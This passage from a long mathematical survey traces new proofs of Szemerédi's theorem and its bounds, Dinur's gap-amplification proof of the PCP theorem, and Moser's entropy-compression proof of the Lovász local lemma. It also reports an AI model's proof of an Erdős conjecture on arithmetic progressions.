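over all x, h and k. For a random set, the four factors are nearly unrelated and the average is close to 0. Two applications of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality show that the proportion of three-term progressions in A differs from α³ by at most the U² norm of f.

For three terms, this is Fourier analysis in another form, since the fourth power of the U² norm equals the sum of the fourth powers of the absolute values of the Fourier coefficients. But the new definition extends to longer progressions. The U³ norm uses three shifts instead of two and multiplies eight values of f, one for each corner of a cube. It controls four-term progressions, and in general the norm with k − 1 shifts controls k-term progressions. The set B has a small U² norm but a large U³ norm, because the third differences of a quadratic are always zero but its second differences are not.

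Most of Gowers's work went into proving that a set with a large norm must follow polynomial waves, such as quadratic ones, on many short progressions. This again makes the set denser than average somewhere. His papers of 1998 (four terms) and 2001 (all lengths) show that a set with no k-term progression has density at most a constant times 1/(ln ln N)^c, with c = 2^(−2^(k+9)). The exponent is tiny (2^(−8192) for k = 4), but Gowers's bound was the first to cover every k with a fixed number of logarithms.

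### Graphs and hypergraphs

A fourth approach grew out of the regularity lemma, which Imre Ruzsa and Szemerédi used in the 1970s to prove the triangle removal lemma. By the latter, if the number of triangles in a graph with n points is small compared with n³, one can remove them all by deleting a number of edges that is small compared with n².

Roth's theorem follows from this lemma. Take three copies of the circle of M numbers. Join x in the first copy to y in the second when y − x is in A, join y to z in the third when z − y is in A, and join x to z when (z − x)/2 is in A. The third difference, (z − x)/2, is halfway between the other two, so x, y and z form a triangle exactly when the three values are in A and either form a progression or are all equal. If A has no three-term progression, each triangle comes from one member of A used three times. There are then αM² triangles, and no two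 share an edge. Since αM² is small compared with M³ when M is large, the lemma implies that deleting fewer than αM² edges can destroy all the triangles. But each triangle needs its own deletion because no two share an edge, which is a contradiction.

This argument uses very little arithmetic. For longer progressions it needs hypergraphs, whose edges join three or more points at once. Peter Frankl and Vojtěch Rödl began a programme to extend the regularity lemma to hypergraphs. In the 2000s Rödl, Brendan Nagle, Mathias Schacht and Jozef Skokan completed it, and Gowers did so separately.

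### Progressions in the primes

In 2004 Ben Green and Tao proved that the primes contain arithmetic progressions of every length (published in 2008). Tao points out that none of the four approaches was enough by itself to prove this, because the primes are too sparse.

Green and Tao placed the primes inside a larger set, roughly the numbers with no small prime factors. This set is also sparse, but the primes make up a positive fraction of it, and its members are spread out much as if at random. They then proved a transference principle: a dense part of such a random-looking set behaves like a dense set of whole numbers. This let them replace the primes with a dense set that has a similar number of progressions and apply Szemerédi's theorem to it.

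The last step requires only that Szemerédi's theorem is true, so the 1975 proof would have been enough. Green and Tao used ideas from the other proofs for the transference principle. They began by adapting Gowers's arguments to sparse sets, and used his uniformity norms to test whether a difference between two sets affects the count of progressions. They learned from the hypergraph proofs how to count patterns in sparse sets. A method from Szemerédi's regularity lemma, which Green had adapted from graphs to sets of numbers, helped them split a set into a structured part and a random-looking part.

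This got them as far as progressions of four terms, in unpublished work. They then noticed that their argument resembled constructions that Bernard Host and Bryna Kra had made while extending Furstenberg's theory. Substituting those constructions extended the result to progressions of every length. Ergodic theory deals with infinite systems and the primes up to N are finite, but Tao had already been working on a finite version of Furstenberg's proof, which helped even though it was incomplete at the time.

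The random-looking set came from outside these four lines of work. Daniel Goldston and Cem Yıldırım had constructed almost exactly what was needed in a paper on gaps between primes. They had retracted the paper because of an unrelated error.

The theorem on primes came 27 years after Furstenberg's proof and only three years after Gowers's second paper. In 2015 David Conlon, Jacob Fox and Yufei Zhao simplified the theorem's proof too, with a shorter route to the transference step that assumes less randomness in the larger set.

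### Bounds for three terms since 2023

In 1946 Felix Behrend constructed sets with no three-term progression and density about exp(−C√(ln N)), for a constant C. He treated the digits of a number as coordinates and kept only points on a sphere, because the midpoint of two distinct points on a sphere is never on it. For decades the known upper bounds on the density were much higher. By 2020 the best was about 1/(ln N)^(1+c) for some small positive c, proved by Thomas Bloom and Olof Sisask.

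In February 2023, two computer scientists, Zander Kelley and Raghu Meka, lowered the bound to exp(−c(ln N)^(1/12)), which has the same shape as Behrend's. They count the ways to write each number as a difference of two members of A. If A has no three-term progressions, these counts are uneven. They then "sift" for two fairly large sets such that nearly all differences between them have high counts. The counts stay high on average under shifts by members of a structured set, so A must be denser than average on a copy of that set. Each round multiplies the density by a fixed factor, so about ln(1/α) rounds are enough, whereas Roth needed about 1/α.

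Bloom and Sisask wrote a self-contained account in the same month. It kept all the main ideas and simplified some technical work with Bohr sets, the structured sets that stand in for subgroups when working with whole numbers. In September 2023 they raised the exponent from 1/12 to 1/9. Raghavan (2026), in *Improved Bounds for 3-Progressions*, raised it to 1/6, apart from a smaller factor. Behrend's sets show that the exponent can't exceed 1/2.

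Raghavan's paper builds on the simplified account, using Bloom and Sisask's notation, their version of the first steps and their statement of the sifting lemma. Its main improvement, sifting repeatedly, follows up a remark in their second paper. Kelley and Meka's original contains the same main ideas, so it could probably have supported the same improvements with more effort. The value of Bloom and Sisask's rewriting is also hard to separate from their skill, since they held the previous record.

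The lower bound has also improved. Behrend's construction gives C ≈ 2.355, and Christian Elsholtz, Zach Hunter, Laura Proske and Lisa Sauermann were the first to improve the constant, to 2.220. Elsholtz and Roth (2026), in *A tower of reducible sets and new lower bounds*, lowered it to 2.171. For the related problem in vector spaces over the three-element field, a different method gives much stronger upper bounds.

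### Longer progressions and Erdős's conjecture

For progressions of five or more terms, Gowers's bound stood until 2024. Improving it required a better description of functions with a large uniformity norm. Gowers had described these functions only on short progressions within their range. In 2012, Green, Tao and Tamar Ziegler found a description for the whole range using nilsequences. These functions generalise polynomial waves and come from the ergodic theory that followed Furstenberg's proof. Their theorem gave no explicit bounds. Freddie Manners obtained the first reasonable ones in 2018, and James Leng, Ashwin Sah and Mehtaab Sawhney improved them greatly in 2024.

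The lines of work begun by Gowers and Furstenberg thus both contributed to the new bound on progressions. *On the Green-Tao theorem for sparse sets* (2026) combines a version of the 2024 theorem with transference to bound how dense a progression-free subset of the primes can be.

| Length | Who and when | Upper bound on density, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Roth, 1953 | 1/ln ln N |
| 3 | Kelley and Meka, 2023 | exp(−c(ln N)^(1/12)) |
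| 3 | Raghavan, 2026 | exp(−(ln N)^(1/6)), nearly |
| 4 | Green and Tao, 2017 | 1/(ln N)^c |
| 5 or more | Gowers, 2001 | 1/(ln ln N)^c |
| 5 or more | Leng, Sah and Sawhney, 2024 | exp(−(ln ln N)^c) |
| Any | OpenAI model, 2026 | exp(−c(ln N)^ε) |

The result in the last row settles a stronger conjecture of Erdős, which says that any set of positive whole numbers whose reciprocals add up to infinity contains arithmetic progressions of every length. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark published in September, listed it among 68 conjectures for AI systems to prove or disprove. A proof by an internal OpenAI model appeared on 6 October in the release accompanying OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

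The conjecture follows quickly from the bound. If a set has no k-term progression, its members between 2^j and 2^(j+1) each have a reciprocal of at most 1/2^j, so together they contribute at most a constant times exp(−c·j^ε) to the sum of reciprocals, where c and ε are positive and depend on k. The total over all j is therefore finite. With the 2024 bound, the corresponding terms are about exp(−(ln j)^c) with c below 1, and their sum is infinite.

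According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), the model's 198-page proof takes the theorem of Leng, Sah and Sawhney on uniformity norms as given and changes what comes after. Earlier arguments moved to a much shorter progression each time the density rose, and these losses built up. The new proof divides the numbers into cells defined by polynomials and controls the precision at each degree to keep these losses small.

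Euler showed in 1737 that the reciprocals of the primes add up to infinity, so the model's result also gives a new proof that the primes contain arithmetic progressions of every length. This proof doesn't need a transference principle or a random-looking set containing the primes. Transference is still useful for sets much sparser than the primes, such as dense subsets of very sparse random sets, where the new bound does not apply.

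## The PCP theorem: Dinur's proof by gap amplification

The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem is a central result of theoretical computer science. It had only an algebraic proof from 1992 until April 2005, when Irit Dinur proved it using graphs in *The PCP theorem by gap amplification*.

### Two forms of the theorem

Suppose someone wants to colour the vertices of a graph with three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. Nobody knows a fast way to find out whether this is possible, but a given colouring is easy to check edge by edge. The problem belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which every yes answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length.

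Checking a proof normally means reading all of it, because a mistake may be anywhere. For example, a colouring of a graph with a million edges may fail at just one edge, and someone who checked 100 random edges would miss the mistake 99.99% of the time.

The PCP theorem states that one can rewrite any proof for an NP question, making it at most polynomially longer, so that a randomised checking program, the verifier, has to read only a constant number of bits, however long the proof is. If the original proof is correct, the verifier always accepts the rewritten one. If the answer to the question is no, the verifier rejects anything offered as a proof with probability at least 1/2, so 20 independent checks bring the risk of a false acceptance below one in a million. Radhakrishnan and Sudan (2006), in *On Dinur's Proof of the PCP Theorem*, estimate that the original verifier read about a million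 bits per check. Johan Håstad later reduced this to three, with an error probability just above 1/2.

The second form is about systems of constraints, which have variables, a fixed set of values called the alphabet, and constraints that each apply to a few variables. In the colouring problem, the variables are the vertices, the alphabet is the three colours, and each edge is a constraint that its ends must differ. The gap of a system is the smallest share of constraints that any assignment of values breaks. A satisfiable system has gap 0. If four vertices are all joined to each other, the best colouring with three colours breaks one of the six constraints, so the gap is 1/6.

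In these terms, the PCP theorem states that distinguishing systems with gap 0 from systems with gap at least 1/2 is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. This is true even if the alphabet size and the number of variables in each constraint are constant.

Each form converts easily into the other. To turn the constraint version into a verifier, we take the proof to be an assignment and have the verifier check one random constraint. In the other direction, each possible sequence of the verifier's coin tosses determines which bits it reads and what test it applies to them, and that test becomes a constraint. The verifier tosses only about log n coins on an input of length n, so there are polynomially many constraints.

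The second form explains why the theorem matters so much for optimisation. Before 1992, the theory of NP could show that finding the best solution was hard, but for most problems it could not rule out a fast algorithm that always came within 0.1% of the best. The PCP theorem showed that for many problems there is some percentage such that no fast algorithm can always come within that percentage of the best, unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm.

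### The algebraic proof of 1992

Sanjeev Arora and Shmuel Safra developed most of the proof, and Arora, Carsten Lund, Rajeev Motwani, Madhu Sudan and Mario Szegedy completed it. They wrote the assignment as a table of values of a polynomial in several variables over a finite field. Two different polynomials of low degree disagree at most points, so an error in one place spreads over most of the table, where random checks can find it. The verifier first tests that the table is close to some low-degree polynomial, then checks the constraints through identities between polynomials. It still reads a few very large symbols, so a second, smaller PCP certifies each of its checks, and this nesting, called composition, is repeated until the symbols have constant size. A reader had to understand low-degree tests, a protocol for checking sums, a way to bundle queries along curves, two further codes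 and the rules for composing PCPs. Radhakrishnan and Sudan describe the early constructions as elementary but "a little too complex". They add that researchers in the 1990s had not found a simple reason why proofs should be checkable in this way.

### Walks on an expander

The older proof kept the gap large throughout and worked to shrink the alphabet. Dinur instead started with a three-colour alphabet and a tiny gap. An unsatisfiable system of a million constraints has a gap of at least one in a million, because every assignment breaks at least one constraint.

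An obvious way to increase the gap is to bundle constraints, so that a bundle of ten fails if any of its members does. A random bundle is then about ten times as likely to fail as a single constraint. But a million constraints form 10⁶⁰ ordered bundles of ten, and each bundle involves up to 20 variables instead of two. Dinur's revised *The PCP Theorem by Gap Amplification* (2007) avoids both problems by using only bundles that lie along a walk in an expander.

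An expander is a graph that has few edges but is very well connected. Every vertex has the same number d of edges, and for some h > 0, every set S of at most half the vertices has at least h|S| edges to the vertices outside it. The numbers d and h do not depend on the size of the graph. Rings are not expanders, because removing two edges cuts off half of a ring of any size. The position of a random walk on an expander quickly becomes almost independent of its starting point, so the edges it crosses behave almost like independent random choices. Computer scientists had already used such walks to repeat randomised algorithms without needing many new random bits.

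Each round of the proof has three steps. The first prepares the constraint graph, which has the variables as vertices and the constraints as edges. A vertex with 500 constraints becomes a cloud of 500 copies, one for each constraint, and a small expander joins the copies with equality constraints. An assignment that gives the copies different values violates many of these constraints, because each minority group of copies has many edges to the rest of the cloud. Dinur then adds another expander over the whole graph, with constraints that are always satisfied, and a loop at each vertex. These additions shrink the gap by a constant factor.

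The second step, graph powering, increases the gap. It keeps the same vertices and turns every walk of t steps into a new constraint between the walk's two ends. The value at each vertex is now a list of values for all the vertices within t/2 steps, which Dinur calls its opinion of its neighbours. A new constraint requires the two lists at its ends to agree wherever they overlap and to satisfy all the old constraints in the area they cover. The verifier still reads only two values, but they are much longer. With d = 10 and t = 10, a million constraints become 10¹⁵. That is far fewer than 10⁶⁰ and, more importantly, a fixed multiple of the original number.

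A cheat can write lists that contradict each other, so Dinur extracts a single assignment from them by a vote. Each vertex v receives the value that appears for it most often in the lists at the ends of random walks of t/2 steps from v. This assignment applies to the old system, so the fraction of old constraints it breaks is at least the old gap. With three colours, the winning value for a vertex has at least a third of the vote. So when a walk crosses a broken constraint near its middle, there is a constant chance that the lists at both ends of the walk contain the winning values for that constraint's vertices. If they do, the new constraint fails.

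About √t positions near the middle of the walk are close enough for this argument, so the average number of such hits per walk is about √t times the old gap. The hits are spread over many walks because, in an expander, a walk that has just crossed a broken edge is soon hardly more likely than any other to cross a second. The gap therefore grows by a factor of about √t, as long as the old gap was below 1/t. Jaikumar Radhakrishnan later improved the factor to t by using walks of random length.

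Amplification greatly enlarges the alphabet. With d = 10, t = 10 and three colours, a list has up to 100,000 entries, so it has up to 3^100,000 possible values. The third step returns to a small alphabet by composition, which Dinur kept from the algebraic proof. An error-correcting code turns each list into bits, and a small system of constraints over eight symbols replaces each large constraint. Systems that involve the same list share the variables that encode it, so an assignment cannot use a different version of the list to satisfy each system. The size of each large constraint does not depend on n, so even a very inefficient replacement multiplies the total size by only a constant.

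Composition reduces the gap again, but by a factor that does not depend on t, so a large enough t makes each full round double the gap. For instance, if the constants from the three steps multiplied to 1/50, Dinur's formula would require walks of 10,000 steps.

### The arithmetic for a million constraints

One round turns a system with gap g into one whose gap is at least the smaller of 2g and some constant α, and multiplies the size by at most a constant C. The true C is enormous, but the table uses C = 10 and α = 1% to show how the gap and the size grow.

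| Round | Guaranteed gap if the system is unsatisfiable | Number of constraints |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 10⁶ |
| 1 | 0.0002% | 10⁷ |
| 5 | 0.0032% | 10¹¹ |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10¹⁶ |
| 14 | 1% | 10²⁰ |

After round 14 the gap stops doubling. The verifier then checks 69 random constraints, which is enough because 0.99⁶⁹ is just under 1/2. Each constraint has two variables of three bits each, so the verifier reads 414 bits, and would read 414 even if the original system had a trillion constraints.

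In general, m constraints need at most about log₂ m rounds. Each round multiplies the size by at most a constant C, so the final size is at most about m · C^(log₂ m) = m^(1 + log₂ C). For C = 10 the exponent is about 4.3. The growth is polynomial because C is constant. Ran Raz's parallel repetition theorem of the 1990s also increases the gap, but bundling all pairs of constraints squares the size, and 14 squarings would turn 10⁶ constraints into 10^98,304.

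### Shorter proofs

The new proof spread quickly. Dinur posted it on 17 April 2005, and by 31 May a course on expanders had covered it in a lecture, with notes in Harsha and Kenthapadi (2005), *Dinur's Proof of the PCP Theorem*. Radhakrishnan simplified the amplification step. Maymounkov, in *On Radhakrishnan's Proof of PCP Gap Amplification*, simplified it again by pretending that every vertex assigns a value to every other, which cut an argument of more than two pages to a couple of lines. The field also gives credit for later proofs. The Gödel Prize went to the original PCP papers in 2001 and to Dinur in 2019 for the new proof, and the 2020 prize honoured another new proof, by Robin Moser and Gábor Tardos.

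Dinur's paper also contained a new theorem about how long a checkable proof has to be. By 2004, algebraic constructions could turn a proof of length n into a checkable one of length n times a power of log n, but the verifier had to read a number of bits that grew with log n. Constructions that required reading only a constant number of bits produced longer proofs. Eli Ben-Sasson and colleagues had asked whether proofs of the shorter length could be checked by reading a constant number of bits, and Dinur showed that they can.

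She did this by starting from Ben-Sasson and Sudan's algebraic construction, in which the gap is already about one over a power of log n, so only about log log n doublings are needed. When n is a million and the gap is 1/20, five rounds are enough. In general, the rounds multiply the proof's length by only another power of log n. Gap amplification alone gives a much longer proof, as the table shows, so the short proofs needed both Dinur's method and the algebraic one.

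Other researchers have reused the steps of the proof directly. *Gap Amplification for Reconfiguration Problems* (2023) adapts the preparation and powering steps to the problem of changing one solution of a constraint system into another, one variable at a time. *Sensitivity Lower Bounds for Approximation Algorithms* (2024) uses powering to study how much an algorithm's output must change when its input changes slightly. In both cases it probably helps that each new constraint depends only on a small neighbourhood of the old graph, whereas changing one value in a polynomial encoding alters most of the table. This suggests that the algebraic proof would have been awkward to use here, though it might still have worked.

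### The barrier at one half and high-dimensional expanders

Many results on approximation require a system with two variables per constraint in which every assignment satisfies only a tiny share of the constraints, such as 1%. In 2005, Andrej Bogdanov gave an example showing that graph powering cannot reduce this share below one half. *Quasi-Linear Size PCPs with Small Soundness from HDX* (Bafna, Minzer and Vyas, 2024) explains the example.

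Suppose the constraints on an expander with no short cycles require the two ends of every edge to have different values, 0 or 1. With a suitable expander, no assignment satisfies much more than half of the constraints. Near any vertex, the graph looks like a tree, which has exactly two assignments in which neighbours always differ. If each vertex chooses one of these two at random as its list, two lists agree on their overlap with probability 1/2, and whenever they agree, they satisfy every constraint in the area. So on average half of the powered constraints hold, as long as the shortest cycle is more than twice as long as the walks. For any fixed walk length, there are expanders large enough to meet this condition. Dikstein and Dinur (2023), in *Agreement theorems for high dimensional expanders in the small soundness regime*, conclude that no choice of starting system can help unless the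 powering construction changes.

Replacing the graph with a high-dimensional expander solved this problem. Such an expander also contains many small groups of mutually joined vertices, and the groups themselves are well connected. The overlaps between groups exclude examples like Bogdanov's. Bafna and colleagues used these expanders to make the satisfiable share arbitrarily small while increasing the size only by a power of log n. In 3-SAT, each constraint is an "or" of three variables or their negations, and random values satisfy 7/8 of the constraints on average. Their result implies that, under a standard assumption about how hard 3-SAT is to solve exactly, any algorithm that guarantees a slightly larger share takes nearly exponential time, at least 2^(n/(log n)^C) for some constant C.

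This result owes a good deal to Dinur's proof, but it also draws on older work. Bafna and colleagues needed to start from a system of nearly linear size with a constant gap, and Dinur's method had supplied one. Their amplification step compares overlapping lists, as hers does, but Oded Goldreich and Safra had introduced such comparisons before her. Researchers had also wanted a more efficient version of parallel repetition before her proof. Bafna and colleagues went back to polynomial codes to reduce the alphabet in the final step.

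In the 2024 construction, the power of log n grows very rapidly as the permitted error shrinks. In 2026, Yotam Dikstein, Dinur, Max Hopkins and Noah Singer replaced it with a fixed power. *A Simple Sub-Polynomial Degree Coboundary Expander* (Hopkins and Ray, 2026) uses a much simpler high-dimensional expander, built from chains of subspaces, but the resulting PCPs are somewhat longer. This construction still needs a code whose codewords can be multiplied, and the only such codes available are algebraic.

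### Where algebra does better

Dana Moshkovitz and Raz had already got past the barrier at one half in 2008, using low-degree tests and a new form of composition. In their construction, the satisfiable share can even tend to zero as the input grows, but the length increases by a factor of about 2^√(log n), which is more than any power of log n.

The shortest known PCPs with a constant number of queries now also come from algebra. *Constant-Query PCPs of length O(n log n) for Circuit-SAT* (Gay and Jeronimo, 2026) constructs proofs of O(n log n) bits for a circuit with n gates and wires, and the verifier reads a constant number of those bits. The previous record combined Ben-Sasson and Sudan's construction with Dinur's amplification, but the new construction has no amplification step. It encodes the values in the circuit with a code that allows both multiplication, for checking the gates, and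 constant-size tests. The remaining factor of log n comes entirely from checking the wiring, which the construction routes through a network about log n layers deep. Whether length O(n) is possible is still open.

An algebraic method matched and exceeded what gap amplification had achieved for short proofs, but 21 years later and with codes that nobody had in 2005. Those codes come from high-dimensional geometry that researchers developed for quantum error correction, within a framework that Dinur later helped develop. Gay and Jeronimo call their constants "astronomical", so the result is only of theoretical interest for now.

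The proof systems used in practice also rely on polynomials. STARKs, which some blockchains use to verify large batches of transactions with little computation, encode a computation as polynomials and test that these have low degree. They relax the PCP setting by letting the prover and verifier exchange messages. Dinur's construction is unsuitable for this purpose because each round of amplification multiplies the proof's length by a huge constant.

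Even the advantage in simplicity that Dinur's proof had over algebraic proofs has shrunk. In *A Simple Algebraic Proof of the PCP Theorem*, Amireddy, Behera and colleagues (2026) prove the theorem with little more than polynomial interpolation, polynomial multiplication and the nesting of one code inside another. Their proof avoids composition, which Dinur still needed. They found that the obstacle in earlier algebraic proofs was testing for low degree while reading only a constant number of bits, and they removed this obstacle with a new encoding of polynomials in one variable. Sudan, who helped complete the original proof in 1992, is a co-author.

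## The Lovász local lemma: Moser's proof as an algorithm

Moser and Tardos won the 2020 Gödel Prize for a new proof of the Lovász local lemma, which Paul Erdős and László Lovász published in 1975. The lemma guarantees that certain problems have a solution no matter how many requirements there are, as long as each requirement interacts with only a limited number of others. The original proof gives no practical way to find a solution. The new proof consists of an algorithm that finds one and an argument that the algorithm stops quickly.

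### The lemma for clauses with ten variables

Suppose we make some random choices and want to avoid every event on a list of bad ones. We have some chance of success if the events are all independent and none is certain, or if their probabilities add up to less than 1. The local lemma covers cases in between. The lecture notes *Lovász Local Lemma* give the symmetric form, in which each bad event has probability at most p and is independent of all the others taken together, except for at most d of them. If e·p·(d + 1) is at most 1, where e is about 2.718, then with positive probability none of the bad events happens.

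The lemma is typically used in logic, on clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", which join variables or their negations with "or". A clause with ten different variables is false for only one of the 1,024 ways to set them, so a random assignment makes it false with probability p = 1/1024. Two clauses are neighbours if they share a variable. If every clause has ten variables and at most d = 375 neighbours, then e·p·(d + 1) is about 0.998, and the lemma applies. Some assignment therefore makes all the clauses true, however many there are. Adding up the probabilities that each clause is false would prove this only for fewer than 1,024 clauses.

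### Why the 1975 proof does not find a solution

The standard proof shows by induction that a bad event A has probability at most 1/(d + 1), even if we know that some of the other bad events did not happen. We split these other events into A's neighbours and non-neighbours. Given that the non-neighbours did not happen, A still has probability at most p. By the induction hypothesis, the probability of also avoiding the neighbours is at least (1 − 1/(d + 1))^d, which is more than 1/e. Knowing that we avoided them can therefore raise the probability of A by at most a factor of e, to at most e·p, which is at most 1/(d + 1). Applying this bound to the m events one by one, we avoid them all with probability at least (1 − 1/(d + 1))^m.

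This number is positive but tiny, roughly 10⁻¹¹⁵⁷ for a million clauses with 375 neighbours each. The true probability can be higher, but even for a million clauses that share no variables it is only about 10⁻⁴²⁴, so guessing is hopeless. Trying every assignment takes exponential time. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) quotes Joel Spencer's remark that the lemma can prove "the existence of a needle in a haystack", and adds that the proof does not provide a method for finding the needle. The lack of a method matters in practice because the lemma's applications include packet routing and scheduling (*Recent constructive results for the Lovász Local Lemma*, 2010).

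József Beck found the first fast algorithm in 1991. It settled most of the formula first, leaving small, separate groups of unresolved clauses, and then searched each group exhaustively. The local lemma guaranteed that the search would succeed. To keep the groups small, Beck had to limit clauses with k variables to about 2^(k/48) neighbours, whereas the lemma allows about 2^k/e. A clause with ten variables could therefore have one neighbour instead of 375, and a clause would need about 411 variables to be allowed 375 neighbours. The table follows the history in *A constructive proof of the general Lovász Local Lemma* (Moser and Tardos, 2009) and ignores constant factors in the first four rows.

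| Algorithm | Neighbours allowed | With 10 variables | With 40 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beck, 1991 | 2^(k/48) | 1 | 1 |
| Alon, 1991 | 2^(k/8) | 2 | 32 |
| Srinivasan, 2008 | 2^(k/4) | 5 | 1,024 |
| Moser, 2008 | 2^(k/2) | 32 | 1 million |
| Moser, 2009 | 2^(k−5) − 1 | 31 | 34 billion |
| Moser and Tardos, 2010 | 2^k/e − 1 | 375 | 404 billion |

### The resampling algorithm

The algorithm that closed the gap is simpler than Beck's. It first gives every variable a random value. As long as some clause is false, it picks a false clause and resamples it, giving all its variables new random values.

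Resampling one clause may make its neighbours false, and repairing those may break still more. Moser (2008), in *A constructive proof of the Lovász Local Lemma*, controlled this by fixing the order of repairs. After resampling a clause, the algorithm repairs any false clauses that overlap with it before moving on. Moser and Tardos then showed that any order works, and extended the method to nearly all known uses of the lemma. Their version requires only that the bad events depend on underlying independent variables.

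Moser and Tardos proved that in the symmetric case, where each bad event has at most d neighbours, the algorithm resamples each event at most 1/d times on average. For a million clauses with 375 neighbours each, that is an average of at most 2,667 resamplings in total. The initial random assignment already makes about 977 clauses false on average, so the repairs make relatively few other clauses false.

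Their proof assigns each resampling a *witness tree*, built by reading the record of the run backwards and collecting the earlier resamplings that could have contributed to this one. A particular tree with s nodes appears with probability at most p^s, since at each node fresh random values must have made the clause false. Different resamplings of the same clause have different trees, so the expected number of resamplings is at most the sum of these probabilities over all possible trees.

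The algorithm also works in parallel, because clauses with no variables in common can be resampled at the same time. Each round selects false clauses that share no variables until no more can be added, then resamples them all. If the lemma's condition holds with a little slack, the expected number of rounds grows only logarithmically with the number of clauses. The algorithm also suits distributed networks, since a processor handling one clause needs to coordinate only with those handling clauses that share its variables.

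The prize citation from SIGACT, the theory group of the Association for Computing Machinery, stresses that the algorithm matches the bounds of the existence proof. It adds that other researchers have used resampling on problems not directly connected to the lemma.

### The compression argument

In a 2009 conference talk, Moser presented a shorter proof that the algorithm stops. According to Lance Fortnow's blog post *A Kolmogorov Complexity Proof of the Lovász Local Lemma* (2009), Moser came up with it while preparing the talk. The version below mostly follows Shen's *Compressibility and probabilistic proofs* (2017).

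The argument relies on the fact that random bits cannot be compressed. There are only 2^(N−c) strings of N − c bits, so at most one in 2^c of all N-bit strings can have a description c bits shorter.

Suppose a formula has n variables and m clauses of ten variables each. To keep the counting simple, assume first that each clause overlaps with at most 128 clauses, including itself. The algorithm goes through the clauses in order and calls a repair routine on each false one. The routine resamples the clause's variables, then calls itself on false overlapping clauses until none is left. Any clause that a resampling makes false overlaps with the resampled clause, so the routine repairs it before finishing. A completed repair therefore never leaves a previously true clause false, and one pass through the clauses is enough.

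Suppose we stop the algorithm after s resamplings. It has used n random bits for the initial values and ten for each resampling, or n + 10s in total. We write down the current values of the variables and a log of the clauses it resampled, in order.

We can recover every random bit from the log and the final values by working backwards. The algorithm resamples a clause only when it is false, and only one setting of its variables makes it false. Suppose the last clause resampled was a short one, "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and its variables now have the values 1, 1, 0. These must be the last three random bits. Before the resampling, the values must have been 0, 1, 0, the only setting that makes the clause false. We restore those values and turn to the previous clause in the log. At the end we have all the bits used for resampling and the initial values.

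The log can be quite short:

- m bits mark which clauses the main pass sent for repair.
- When a repair calls another repair, 1 bit records that this happened and 7 bits identify which of the 128 overlapping clauses it was.
- When a repair finishes, 1 bit records that.

Each resampling thus uses 10 random bits but adds at most 9 bits to the log. After s resamplings, the log and the current values together describe n + 10s random bits in n + m + 9s bits, which is s − m fewer. The chance that random bits can be described this briefly is at most 1 in 2^(s−m), so the probability that the algorithm makes as many as m + 20 resamplings is less than one in a million. Since the algorithm stops only when every clause is true, this also proves that a solution exists.

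With 375 neighbours, this log is too long. Identifying one of 376 clauses takes 8.55 bits even with ideal coding, and the two other bits bring the total to 10.55 per resampling. Messner and Thierauf's *A Kolmogorov Complexity Proof of the Lovász Local Lemma for Satisfiability* uses a shorter log. It arranges the resamplings in trees, where each new resampling becomes a child of an earlier one that overlaps with it. Every node has 376 numbered places for children, one for each clause that could follow it, so a child's place identifies its clause and the log only has to record the shape of the trees. The trees do not preserve the order of clauses that don't overlap, but the backward reconstruction works without it.

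By their formula, the shape takes about 9.995 bits per resampling. Each resampling therefore saves less than 0.005 bits, but for a million clauses the accumulated saving implies that the algorithm almost certainly stops within about 5.7 million resamplings. This bound is much weaker than the average of 2,667 that Moser and Tardos obtained from witness trees, so the more elementary proof gives less information about the running time.

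### From a conference talk to a named technique

The proof in Moser's conference paper uses an early form of witness trees. The shorter compression argument is not in the paper. Moser presented it in his talk, and people who missed the talk learned it from blogs.

Fortnow's post of 2 June 2009 stated Moser's proof in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. Richard Lipton published *Moser's Method of Bounding a Program Loop* (2009) on the same day. In Lipton's version, Alice has a random string and sends Bob messages as the program runs, and Bob uses them to work out more and more of the string. If the program ran too long, she would have sent him r random bits in fewer than r bits of messages. Theorists knew other proofs by encoding, including one of the switching lemma, but Lipton thought this exact argument was new and advised readers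 to plan on using it.

Two months later, in *Moser's entropy compression argument*, Tao restated Fortnow's version using Shannon entropy and named the technique. He also placed it alongside four standard ways of showing that a process must stop, in which some quantity keeps rising or falling until it reaches a limit. The quantity is density in Roth's proof about three-term progressions, for example, and the space needed to describe the algorithm's state in Moser's argument. Tao did not yet know of an application in his own fields.

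These posts restated Moser's argument, and some evidence suggests that researchers used them. Messner and Thierauf cite Fortnow's post for the argument in the talk, and by December 2011 Tao's name for the method, "entropy compression", was in the title of a research paper, *Nonrepetitive Colouring via Entropy Compression*. The method might well have spread anyway, because many theorists had heard the talk and Moser had promised to write it up. SIGACT, in its citation, traces entropy compression to the witness trees instead. The two are closely related, and Fialho, de Lima and Procacci later established a formal connection between them in *Moser–Tardos resampling algorithm, entropy compression method and the subset gas*.

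### Better colourings than the lemma gives

The 2011 paper, by Vida Dujmović, Gwenaël Joret, Jakub Kozik and David Wood, used compression to improve on the local lemma. A colouring of a graph is nonrepetitive if no path has a sequence of colours whose second half repeats its first half, like the letters of "hotshots". Noga Alon and colleagues had used the lemma to show that if each vertex has at most Δ neighbours, some constant times Δ² colours are enough. Wanless and Wood (2020) recount in *A general framework for hypergraph colouring* that further work with the lemma lowered the constant from 36 to 16, 12.2 and 10.4. Dujmović and colleagues reduced it to 1, apart from lower-order terms. For Δ = 1,000, later versions of their bound give about 1.2 million colours instead of 10.4 million.

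The algorithm colours the vertices one at a time at random. When a path of 2i vertices becomes repetitive, it erases the colours on the half that contains the newest vertex and logs the path. The erased colours can be recovered from the other half. At most about i·Δ^(2i−1) such paths pass through a given vertex, while there are Δ^(2i) ways to choose i colours from Δ², so naming the path usually takes less space than listing the colours. With a few more than Δ² colours, the space saved is enough to hold the rest of the log.

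Bernshteyn, in *A Generalization of the Lovász Local Lemma*, calls it somewhat unexpected that using compression directly gives better results than citing the lemma. The gain depends on the problem. There is almost no gain for logical clauses, because Gebauer, Szabó and Tardos (2016) showed in *The local lemma is asymptotically tight for SAT* that the lemma's bound is essentially the best possible there. For clauses of ten variables, Messner and Thierauf raised the limit from 375 neighbours to 376.

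### Rosenfeld's counting argument

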